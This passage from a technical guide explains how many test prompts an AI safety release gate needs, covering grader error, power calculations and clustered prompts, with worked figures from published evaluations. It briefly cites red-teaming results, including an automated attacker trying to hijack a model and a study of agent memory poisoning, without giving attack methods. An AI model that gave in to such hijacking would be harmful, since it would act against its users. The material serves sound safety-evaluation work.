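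When failures are rare or there are few human labels, the correction can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the false-flag rate for one film catalogue was estimated from very few labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

*Noisy but Valid* adjusts the limit instead of the result. The flagged rate has to be below f + (r − f) × limit, by a margin that allows for uncertainty in r and f. For a grader with a sensitivity (r) of 70% and a false-flag rate (f) of 0.2%, criterion C's adjusted limit is 0.27%, while a flawless candidate would have a flagged rate of 0.2%. Even if the team knew r and f exactly, it would need roughly 31,000 prompts for an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates. In practice it has to estimate f, and 1,000 good responses graded by people would leave a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, twice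 the gap between the rates. The paper warns that its approximations may be imprecise for rare failures, and its main illustration uses a limit of 25%.

Raw grades aren't a sound alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that false-positive rates rise sharply when tests use uncorrected grades, but stay under control when tests use human labels to correct the grades. For a limit as low as 0.1%, though, removing grading errors is better than adjusting for them.

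### How accurate automated graders are

Ghafouri tested six automated graders by inserting 416 errors into correct records of clinical agents' work. With full information, the graders caught between 71% and 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct records. If 1% of records contained errors, a quarter of the best grader's warnings would point to real errors, and if 0.1% did, about 3% would.

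Using several graders helped only a little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Combining all six raised the score for telling faulty records from correct ones from 0.81 to about 0.85. Adding a rule-based checker helped more, raising the share of errors caught from 87% with a majority vote of the graders alone to 97%. These were artificial errors in a simulated record system, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

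A grader's accuracy also varies with the model it is grading. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used safety graders on more than five million responses. The graders' measured rates of harmful responses differed by up to 24% depending on the model, and by up to 25% depending on the type of attack. The team therefore can't assume that error rates measured on its previous model apply to the candidate. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 grades by hand for each new attack or defence. This would reveal a badly broken grader, but finding no false flags among 100 good responses only shows that the false-flag rate is below about 3%. A grader with a rate just under 3% could still falsely flag nearly 90 of 3,000 good responses.

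### Human review of flagged and unflagged responses

The easiest remedy for false flags is to have people review every flagged response and count only the violations they confirm. Reviewing six flags takes very little time. Review also changes which grader is best, because the team can tolerate many false flags in exchange for fewer misses. The table shows how four of Ghafouri's graders would perform on the team's 3,000 responses, assuming that their error rates carry over, that reviewers make no mistakes and that they confirm no severe violations.

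| Grader | Errors caught | False-flag rate | False flags to review | Upper bound for criterion C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 30 | 0.141% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 90 | 0.117% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 150 | 0.112% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 420 | 0.104% |

The last grader would be hopeless on its own, but it is the best of the four when people check its flags.

Few of the false flags will probably be on harmless responses. Dobi and colleagues found that false flags at Pinterest were typically on borderline material. The hypothetical team's false severe flags are most likely to be on serious violations that fall just short of severe, so the reviewers need a precise definition of the difference between serious and severe.

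The team also has to audit unflagged responses, because reviewing flagged ones doesn't reveal what the grader missed. A random audit can expose a grader that misses common violations, but it is a weak test for rare ones. If reviewers read 500 unflagged responses and find no severe violations, the rate of missed ones could still be 0.6%, six times criterion C's limit.

A more efficient check is to give the grader responses known to contain severe violations, mixed in with ordinary ones. If it catches 59 out of 59, the team can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 95%. At that sensitivity, criterion C needs 3,152 clean responses. The team can require both results without raising the 5% risk of passing a model that violates C. If the grader's true sensitivity is below 95%, it has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. If its sensitivity is 95% or higher, a model at the limit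 has less than a 5% chance of producing 3,152 clean responses. The known violations have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to guarantee.

People miss violations too. When Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently check the same 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. The team should therefore have two people read each response in the audit without seeing the automated grades, since a grade can sway a reader towards it.

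### Does the dataset qualify?

The final table assumes that the 3,000 prompts pass the other checks, that the automated grader catches 70% of violations at every severity level, and that reviewers remove all false flags. The counts are typical for a good candidate whose true violation rates are one fifth of each limit.

| Criterion | Limit | Confirmed violations | Upper bound, allowing for misses | Does the dataset qualify? |
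|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any violation | 5% | 21 | 1.4% | Yes |
| B, serious | 1% | 4 | 0.44% | Yes |
| C, severe | 0.1% | 0 | 0.14% | No. With 3,000 prompts, the grader would have to catch 99.8% of severe violations. |

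## Calculating the power of each criterion

If the team fixes its grading so that it catches every violation and removes every false flag, the number of prompts a criterion needs ranges from 59 to well over 100,000. It depends on the limit, the candidate's true failure rate and how often the team is willing to reject a good candidate.

### The smallest test that can pass

The smallest dataset that can test a criterion is one on which only a clean result, with no failures at all, counts as a pass. A model whose true failure rate equals the limit L gets through one item without failing with probability 1 − L, and through n independent items with probability (1 − L)^n. To keep to its significance level α, the team needs this probability to be no higher than α:

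(1 − L)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − L)

At the 5% level, ln(α) is −2.996. For criterion A, ln(0.95) is −0.0513, so n must be at least 58.4, which rounds up to 59 prompts. The same calculation gives 299 prompts for criterion B and 2,995 for criterion C.

For small limits, ln(1 − L) is close to −L, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the required number is about 3/L. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, gives 60, 300 and 3,000 prompts for the three criteria. Conversely, n clean responses give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the shortcut gives a bound of 0.58%, and Kaur calculates the exact bound as 0.57%. Tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% raises the number of clean responses needed for criterion C to 4,603.

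### Why the smallest test rejects most good candidates

With 2,995 prompts, the test of criterion C is valid but has little power. A candidate whose true severe violation rate is 0.05%, half the limit, completes all the prompts without a severe violation only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it does so 74% of the time.

These percentages are almost the same for every criterion. If the candidate's true rate is a fraction f of the limit, its chance of a clean result on the smallest possible dataset is about α^f. With α = 0.05, a candidate at half the limit has a chance of about √0.05, or 22%, whether the limit is 5% on 59 prompts or 0.1% on 2,995.

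For 80% power, f must be about 0.074, so the candidate's true rate must be less than a thirteenth of the limit. For criterion C, that means no more than one severe violation in about 13,400 responses. A team that tests on the smallest possible dataset in effect requires a much better model than its criterion describes.

Collecting more prompts while still requiring zero severe violations lowers the power further. On 6,000 prompts, a candidate at half of C's limit would have only a 5% chance of showing no severe violations. More prompts increase power only if the team also allows more failures.

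### The exact calculation

The team can calculate the power for any number of prompts in four steps. Criterion B on 1,000 prompts serves as the example.

1. Choose a true failure rate at which the model ought to pass. For B, the team chooses 0.5%, half the limit.
2. Find the largest number of failures that a model exactly at the limit would stay within no more than 5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 1% would show four or fewer serious violations in 1,000 prompts 2.9% of the time, and five or fewer 6.6% of the time. The team can therefore allow four.
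3. Calculate the probability that a model with the chosen true rate stays within that number. At 0.5%, the candidate shows four or fewer serious violations 44% of the time, so the power is 44%.
4. If the power is too low, increase the number of prompts and repeat. For B, it first reaches 80% at 1,941 prompts, with up to 12 serious violations allowed.

In symbols, with X as the number of failures, p as the true rate and c as the number allowed:

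- c is the largest whole number for which P(X ≤ c), calculated at rate L, is at most α
- power = P(X ≤ c), calculated at rate p

A spreadsheet is enough for these calculations. In Excel, BINOM.DIST(4, 1000, 0.01, TRUE) returns the 2.9% in step 2, and changing 0.01 to 0.005 returns the 44% in step 3.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for systems that act only when a prediction looks reliable enough, such as an agent deciding whether to make a tool call. The exact upper confidence bound is within the limit if and only if there are c or fewer failures, so a team can calculate its chance of passing before it collects data. In the paper's 432 simulated settings, the calculated and simulated pass rates differed by an average of 0.00067.

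Changing the confidence bound won't reduce the number of prompts needed. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a study of systems that check a model's reasoning, explains that for a fixed number of independent pass/fail items, the exact binomial test is the most powerful valid test that doesn't add randomness of its own. The study also compared two alternative bounds in 21 settings, and neither did better in any of them. Any method said to establish criterion C with 1,000 clean responses must therefore accept a higher risk of false release or use some other information.

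### Power for the three criteria

The table gives the power for each criterion when the candidate's true rate is half the limit, so 2.5% for A, 0.5% for B and 0.05% for C.

| Prompts | A, any violation | B, serious | C, severe | Most severe violations that pass C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 66% | 22% | 0% | no result passes |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 44% | 0% | no result passes |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 92% | 22% | 0 |
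| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 44% | 4 |
| 19,439 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% | 12 |

A dataset of 1,000 prompts is more than enough for A, but it is about half the size B needs for 80% power and far too small for C. With 3,000 prompts, the team can test A and B well, but it would still reject this candidate on C nearly four times out of five.

To reach 80% power when the true rate is half the limit, A needs 361 prompts, B needs 1,941 and C needs 19,439. Each number is about six and a half times the size of the smallest dataset that can pass. The number of prompts needed is roughly proportional to 1/L, so a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many.

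With 19,439 prompts, the team would release a candidate with 12 observed severe violations. This is statistically justified, because the observed rate is 0.06% and the upper confidence bound is just under the 0.1% limit, but many teams would still balk at releasing it. If nobody would approve a model with even one known severe violation, the team should say so when it sets the criterion, because it is then really requiring zero observed violations. A candidate whose true rate is half the limit would have less than a 0.01% chance of meeting that requirement on 19,439 prompts.

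### Why extra prompts can reduce the power

For criterion C, the power is 52% with 9,151 prompts but only 44% with 10,000. The team can allow four severe violations at either size, and the candidate is more likely to exceed that limit on the larger dataset. The limit doesn't rise to five until 10,511 prompts, where the power jumps up again. Exact power therefore follows a sawtooth pattern as the number of prompts increases, jumping each time the limit rises and falling in between.

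Being one prompt short can therefore lower the power from 82% to 73%. With 19,439 prompts, the team can allow 12 severe violations, but with 19,438 it can allow only 11.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which tests whether a provider has secretly swapped one model for another, chooses the smallest sample size at which power is high enough and stays high enough at every larger size. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, requires enough power at the planned size and at each of the next nine sizes.

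Bayizere's check would be too short for criterion C, where the jumps in power are more than 1,000 prompts apart. It would accept 19,439 prompts, but power drops below 80% at around 19,800 and reaches 76% before the next jump. Power stays at or above 80% from 21,883 prompts on, so a team that wants some spare prompts should plan for about 22,000.

### Choosing the true rate

The true rate the team chooses in step 1 affects the sample size more than any other choice. The table gives the smallest number of prompts that provides at least 80% power for criterion C.

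| True rate of severe violations | Share of the limit | Prompts | Severe violations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | one tenth | 4,742 | 1 |
| 0.02% | one fifth | 6,294 | 2 |
| 0.05% | one half | 19,439 | 12 |
| 0.08% | four fifths | about 140,000 | about 120 |

When the true rate is close to the limit, the number of prompts needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many prompts.

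Bayizere's plan is a good published example because it gives the assumed true rate behind each sample size. The project is a classifier that judges the urgency of messages from patients in Rwanda. One requirement is that it recognise more than 91% of critical cases. If it truly recognises 97%, the test needs 145 cases. At 95%, the rate Bayizere assumes, it needs 365, and at 93% it needs 1,535.

Another requirement is that the classifier label fewer than 1% of critical cases as routine. Finding no such errors in 368 critical cases would be enough. The plan is to use 720, which assumes a true rate of 0.2%; a true rate of 0.5% would require 2,470. These figures are higher than the hypothetical team's for criterion B because Bayizere accepts only a 2.5% chance of a false pass. They also assume that the cases are independent, and Bayizere warns that this assumption makes them too low.

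Priye and colleagues compare how the true rate and the number of groups tested affect the required sample size. With a limit of 10% and a true rate of 5%, one group needs 179 examples for 80% power. With fifty groups, each needs 450, because the researchers divide the significance level by fifty. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. The hypothetical team doesn't need to divide its significance level, because it releases nothing unless every criterion passes.

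The team should calculate power at the highest rate at which rejecting the candidate would be a mistake, not at the rate it hopes its model has. An optimistic rate allows a smaller dataset, but if a model with a 0.05% rate of severe violations would be a clear improvement for users, the team needs a test that such a model usually passes.

Records of how earlier models behaved in use can show which rates are realistic, but a small pilot usually can't. Finding no severe violations in 500 pilot prompts is compatible with any true rate up to 0.6%, which includes every rate in the table and rates well above the limit. It is safer to calculate the power at several rates and consider all the results before choosing the number of prompts.

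### When a higher limit needs more data

As with criteria B and C earlier, the lowest limit doesn't always need the most items. Bayizere also requires accuracy above 82%, or an error rate below 18%. Testing this takes 710 items, almost as many as the 1% limit, because the assumed true error rate of 14% is close to 18%, while the 0.2% assumed for the 1% limit is far below it.

Comparisons with an earlier model can be even more demanding. Suppose the team adds a fourth criterion, that the share of acceptable answers must not fall by a full percentage point from the previous model's. Both models answer the same prompts. Each prompt scores +1 if only the candidate's answer is acceptable, −1 if only the previous model's answer is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in the share of acceptable answers.

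Suppose the two models differ on 10% of prompts and neither is truly better. The scores then have an average of zero and a variance of 0.10. The number of prompts for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.01²

The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The 0.10 is the share of prompts on which the models differ, and the 0.01 is the margin of one percentage point. The result is about 6,200 prompts.

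Criterion C needs 4,742 prompts if the candidate's true rate of severe violations is a tenth of the limit. With 5,000 prompts, the test of C would then have 91% power, but the comparison would have only 72%. The comparison would therefore be the strictest criterion, although its margin is ten times as large as C's limit.

The comparison takes so many prompts because the prompts on which the models differ add noise even when the differences cancel out. On 3,000 prompts, the team would expect about 300 differences, and the random variation in how these split between the two models is large compared with a one-point change. The candidate would pass only if it lost at most one more prompt than it won, which would happen about 53% of the time.

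The number of prompts needed also depends on the assumption of no true loss. The team needs about 24,700 prompts if the candidate is truly half a point worse than the previous model, which the criterion permits, and about 2,700 if it is truly half a point better.

Testing both models on the same prompts takes far fewer prompts than testing them on separate sets, which would require about 11,100 per model if each gives acceptable answers 90% of the time. Anthropic found that the question scores of leading models usually have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7. For two models with 90% acceptable answers, as the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of prompts on which they differ falls from 12.6% to 5.4%, and the number of prompts needed falls from 7,800 to 3,300. The team can estimate this share from earlier pairs of versions before it fixes the size of the dataset.

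### Normal approximations near zero failures

The formula for the comparison uses the normal distribution, which is accurate enough when there are hundreds of differences. It is inaccurate when there are only a few failures, as there usually are for criteria B and C.

The usual normal approximation adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed failure rate. Suppose the graders find one serious violation in 300 responses. The observed rate and its standard error are then 0.33% and 0.33 percentage points, and the one-sided upper bound is 0.88%. The candidate would appear to pass criterion B, but it fails because the exact bound is 1.57%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 20% chance of producing at most one serious violation in 300 responses, so using the normal approximation would give the team four times the false-release risk it had accepted.

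The method doesn't work when there are no failures. The standard error is then zero, so the upper bound is also zero, and a clean result on ten prompts would meet any limit.

These problems appear in published results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes a test on 300 harmful requests about elections. The model gave a harmless response to 99.67% of them, with a margin of ±0.66 points, so the interval extends past 100%. With the instructions used on Anthropic's website, the rate was 100%, with no margin. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.99%, though a reader could take the lack of a margin to mean that there is no uncertainty.

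Formulas based on the normal approximation can also give the wrong number of prompts when a team plans a test. For criterion C and a true rate of 0.01%, the standard formula gives 4,505 prompts for 80% power. With 4,505 prompts, the team can allow no severe violations, so the actual power is 64%. The formula is more accurate at a true rate of 0.05% because there are more failures to count. It gives about 20,050 prompts, 3% more than the exact answer. A computer can do the exact calculation almost instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation for failure rates.

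### Power calculated from the observed result

The team should also calculate power before the test, using the true rate it chose, rather than afterwards from the observed rate. Suppose it tests 3,000 prompts and finds one severe violation, so the candidate fails criterion C. If someone then calculates power from the observed rate of 0.033%, the result is 37%, and the team might argue that the test was too weak for the failure to count.

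But the 37% adds no information beyond the result itself. Every candidate with one severe violation in 3,000 prompts would get the same figure, so it can't distinguish an unlucky good candidate from a bad one. If the graders had found no severe violations, the formula would have given a power of 100%, since a model that never fails always passes. The calculated power therefore depends on whether the candidate passed, although the test's power for a candidate at half the limit was 22% either way.

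Kaur's template for reporting safety tests asks developers to choose the smallest effect they want to detect before the test, and to state the power for that effect. After the test, an upper confidence bound describes the remaining uncertainty better than power does. One severe violation in 3,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.16%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit.

### What published test counts can support

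The same arithmetic shows which limits other developers' tests could have supported. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for an AI assistant that answers questions about marketing data. A new version passes if it responds quickly enough, succeeds on at least 80% of tasks, keeps track of context in at least 90% of research conversations, handles at least 95% of safety tests correctly and cites sources in at least 80% of the answers that need them. In 38 runs of 13 to 133 tests each, the gate passed 36 versions and rejected two.

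The gate uses an observed-rate rule. Under the upper-bound rule, the four thresholds would limit the true failure rate to 20%, 10%, 5% and 20%, and meeting them would take at least 14, 29, 59 and 14 tests, respectively, with no failures. Two of the runs had only 13 tests in total, so even with perfect results they were one test short of showing that the assistant succeeds on 80% of tasks.

The larger runs support the claim about task success. In the worst of them, the assistant succeeded on 97 of 106 tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 14% on its failure rate, below the 20% limit.

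The safety results are much weaker. Maiorano reports them as percentages, without the number of safety tests in each run. But even if every test had been a safety test, none of the 38 runs would have shown a failure rate below 5%. The largest runs had 133 tests, so they could have at most two failures and still show this, and a reported pass rate of 97% would mean about four failures. The average pass rate across all runs was 97.1%. If the assistant's true failure rate is 3%, it would take about 600 safety tests for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%.

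Maiorano's gate can still detect large drops in quality. The two rejected versions cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them, against a threshold of 80%. The tests also include problems found in earlier versions, and checking that those problems haven't returned doesn't require generalizing to a wider population.

Anthropic's tests are larger. Anthropic (2026) gives the number of items for several tests in the system card and in a summary of results for its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. It reports the results as measurements, not as tests against a limit, so the table shows only which limits the counts could support. The last two rows come from Gray Swan, an AI security company, whose automated attacker tried to extract information about hacking from Claude Fable 5.1. "Dual-use" requests have both harmful and legitimate uses.

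| Test | Failures | Upper bound | Lowest whole-number limit supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, harmful election requests, no added instructions | 1 of 300 | 1.57% | 2% |
| Fable 5.1, harmful election requests, Anthropic's website | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| Haiku 5.5, harmful election requests | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| Haiku 5.5, legitimate election requests refused | 1 of 300 | 1.57% | 2% |
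| Fable 5.1, harmful hacking requests | 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| Fable 5.1, dual-use hacking requests | 2 of 100 | 6.2% | 7% |

None of these counts could support a limit of 0.1%.

The system card reports many other failure rates with margins but no item counts, and readers can't reliably work out the counts from the margins. On harmful requests in seven languages, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time (±0.73 points) without added instructions and 99.53% of the time (±0.08 points) on Anthropic's website. If these were ordinary 95% margins for independent responses, they would imply about 3,600 responses in the first setting and 28,000 in the second.

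One test of Haiku 5.5 may be too small for a 0.1% limit despite its 10,800 attempts, because they cover only 54 scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to hijack the model 200 times in each scenario and succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, up to five successes would be compatible with a 0.1% limit, but attempts on the same scenario are closely related.

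## Allowing for related items and repeated samples

The calculations so far assume that the prompts are independent, so a failure on one doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Suppose the team could obtain only 300 real user requests, so it turned each one into a template and generated ten prompts from it by changing names, products and wording. The resulting 3,000 prompts provide much less information than 3,000 independent ones and may not be enough to test criterion C. The ten prompts from one template are nearly the same request, so if the first causes no failure, the other nine probably won't either.

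Prompts can also be related because they use the same source document or scenario, or come from the same user. Several responses to a single prompt are more closely related still. (Dependence between the criteria, which arises because one response can count towards A, B and C, is a different matter.)

### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster, and the intraclass correlation measures how alike the items in a cluster are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. The correlation is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all the prompts from a template pass or fail together. When failures are rare, it is roughly the probability that a prompt fails given that another prompt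 from the same template failed.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the measured failure rate. For clusters of m items, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the team's 3,000 prompts carry as much information as about 811 independent ones.

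Finding no severe violations in 811 independent prompts gives an upper bound of 0.37%, so the candidate fails criterion C, but it can still pass A and B. A candidate whose true rates are a fifth of the limits would typically show 30 violations, six of them serious, giving upper bounds of roughly 1.8% for A and 0.7% for B. However, for a candidate whose true rates are half the limits, the power of the test of B falls from 92% to about 42%, while the power for A is still about 98%.

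Kaur points out that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is an approximation. The beta-binomial model is a more principled method, which gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If the correlation is 0.3, this model gives an upper bound of 0.23% for the team's clean result. The approximation is therefore cautious here, but both bounds are well above 0.1%. Under the same model, a team that ignored the templates would pass a candidate exactly at C's limit 27% of the time rather than 5%.

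Generating more prompts from the same templates won't solve the problem. With 100 prompts per template, the team would have 30,000 prompts but an effective sample size of only 977. The effective size could never exceed 300 / 0.3 = 1,000, however many prompts the team generated. To reach an effective size of 2,995 with ten prompts per template, the team would need 1,109 templates.

### The size of the correction in published evaluations

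A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. This method starts from the usual standard error and adds a term for how much results in the same cluster vary together. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The last two columns of the table follow from Miller's figures, since the design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the usual one.

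| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / usual standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

MGSM is the closest to the team's dataset, with ten versions of each question, and its design effect implies a correlation of about 0.28.

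Questions that a program generates can be far more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was 0.90 and the design effect was about 40, which left an effective sample size of 127 to 133. Allowing for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

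Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation of the score differences within a subject was only 0.001, but the design effect was still 1.88. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5 because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects.

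Safety prompts often lack labels showing which ones are related. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to group those with similar meanings. They ran two small open models 25 times on each of four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security testing tool. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

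Their corrected intervals are sometimes narrower than the usual ones. On one set, the usual estimate for a model was 31% (interval 22% to 40%), and the corrected estimate was 26% (interval 24% to 28%). The corrected interval covers only the clusters in that set, weighted equally, so it wouldn't be suitable for a limit on the failure rate across all user requests.

### Estimating the correlation without any failures

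The team can estimate the correlation for criterion A from its own results by checking whether the violations are concentrated in a few templates. It can't do this for criterion C if it finds no severe violations, because the results then don't vary, and the share of the variance that comes from differences between templates is zero divided by zero. The clustered standard error is also zero, as is every estimate from resampling whole templates.

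One or two failures give little information about the correlation within templates. If the team finds two severe violations in different templates, the estimated correlation is about zero and the design effect is 1. If both are in the same template, the estimated correlation is 0.11 and the design effect is 2. A strict criterion therefore needs a correction that the team can't get from that criterion's own data.

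The cautious solution is to count templates instead of prompts. If 1% of prompts fail, at least 1% of templates must have a failure among their ten prompts, so an upper bound on the share of such templates is also an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts. No failures in 300 templates gives a bound of 0.99%. This holds however strongly the prompts within a template are related, as long as the templates themselves are independent. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves a similar guarantee for choosing a cutoff score. That guarantee needs no estimate of the correlation, and the team's 3,000 prompts would count as 300 observations under it.

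*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, reports no occurrences of an event in 141 trials. Counting each trial separately gave an upper bound of 2.65% on the event's rate. But the trials came from only nine configurations, and counting configurations instead gives a bound of about 30% by the same method. The paper withdraws an earlier claim that running four times as many trials had tightened the bound about fourfold, because the extra trials had added only two configurations. It also notes that when clusters differ in size, the m in the design effect should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of items. Here that is 26.3, compared with a simple average cluster size of 15.7.

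Counting templates is too harsh for the other criteria. A template with one violation in ten prompts would count as a failure, so a candidate with 30 violations spread over more than eight templates would fail criterion A. A single serious violation would be enough to fail criterion B.

The alternative for criterion C is to borrow a correlation from milder failures of the same candidate or from severe failures of earlier models. Milder failures are easier to find, but their correlation may differ. Noonan scored 14,041 sentences with a name-recognition model, grouped them by document, and repeatedly drew whole documents totalling about 1,000 sentences. Such a sample estimated the median score as precisely as 217 independent sentences would. The equivalent number rose to 621 for the 95th percentile because the correlation within documents fell from 0.135 to 0.027.

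Medical data show a similar but looser pattern. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, which covers severe complications of pregnancy, reports a within-cluster correlation of 0.248 for postpartum haemorrhage, which affected 12.5% of cases, and 0.005 for uterine rupture, which affected 0.3%. If severe violations behave the same way, a correlation borrowed from milder ones will be too high, which is the safer error. Severe hypertension was an exception, with a correlation of 0.334 compared with 0.183 for hypertensive complications of any kind. The same could easily happen with a language model if one template contained a jailbreak that almost always led to a severe violation.

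Earlier models are a better guide when the team has recorded enough of their severe failures on the same templates. The correlation in *DiagnosticIQ* was stable, between 0.87 and 0.91 for all 30 models. Safety failures may not be as stable, particularly if the developer has changed the safety training between versions.

The team also has to check which scale a borrowed correlation is on. The design effect needs the correlation between the failures themselves, but correlations from logistic models are often given on the logistic scale, where they are much larger. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found this difference for diabetes care in UK general practices. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.3 on the logistic scale corresponds to about 0.003 between failures, if the differences between templates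 follow a normal distribution on that scale.

The table shows what the team could conclude from 3,000 prompts with no severe violations, and how many ten-prompt templates it would need to pass criterion C with no such violations. The last row is equivalent to counting templates rather than prompts.

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Upper bound | Templates needed for C |
|---|---|---|---|
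| 0 | 3,000 | 0.0998% | 300 |
| 0.03 | 2,362 | 0.13% | 381 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 570 |
| 0.3 | 811 | 0.37% | 1,109 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.99% | 2,995 |

The present dataset fails criterion C for any correlation above about 0.0002, because it has only five more prompts than the criterion would require with no correlation. The assumed correlation matters more when the team plans a larger dataset. The team should choose the value before the test and also report the bound from counting templates, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the assumption.

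### Sampling the same prompt many times

When a team is short of prompts, the value of sampling each one repeatedly depends on whether the candidate's failures are concentrated on particular prompts. Suppose the team collects ten responses to each of 300 prompts, so that each prompt is a cluster. If the candidate produces a severe violation every time on 0.5% of prompts and never on the rest, the repeats add nothing, and the team still has a 22% chance of finding no violations. If instead every response to every prompt independently has a 0.5% chance of being a severe violation, the team is almost certain to find at least one among the 3,000 responses.

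Most models fall between these extremes. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Here n is the number of prompts and K is the number of responses to each. Increasing K reduces only the second part. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, two responses per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same split for AI agents.

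Repeated sampling measures the failure rate on a particular prompt, which is useful when the requirement covers a fixed list of requests. Ten responses without a failure show only that the rate on that prompt is below 26%, and it takes 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. For a limit on all user requests, the same number of responses to different prompts is at least as informative, so repeats make sense mainly when prompts cost much more than responses.

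Extra responses to the same question help least when the model answers it consistently. NIST compared two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered questions about small tables more consistently than questions about logical fallacies, and their success varied more from one table question to another. Extra responses would therefore help less with the table questions.

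*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, is close to the extreme case. It ran each model 6,750 times on 225 short scenarios, with settings that made the responses to a scenario nearly identical. Treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name particular people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. The paper doesn't apply this correction when it compares the models, because having them all answer the same prompts makes the comparison more precise.

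Published results can be impossible to interpret if they mix prompts and responses. Kaur describes a test from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card that used 328 prompts and five responses to each. The card reports harmful output on four prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can lead to harm. It doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate that users would encounter.

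Repeated grading adds even less information than repeated sampling. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgments of the same item by one automated grader were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments. If the grader misses a severe violation once, it will probably miss it again.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model jointly estimates each cluster's failure rate and how much the rates vary between clusters. When a cluster has little data, the model relies more on data from the other clusters, which moves that cluster's estimate towards the overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian models of this kind to AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute.

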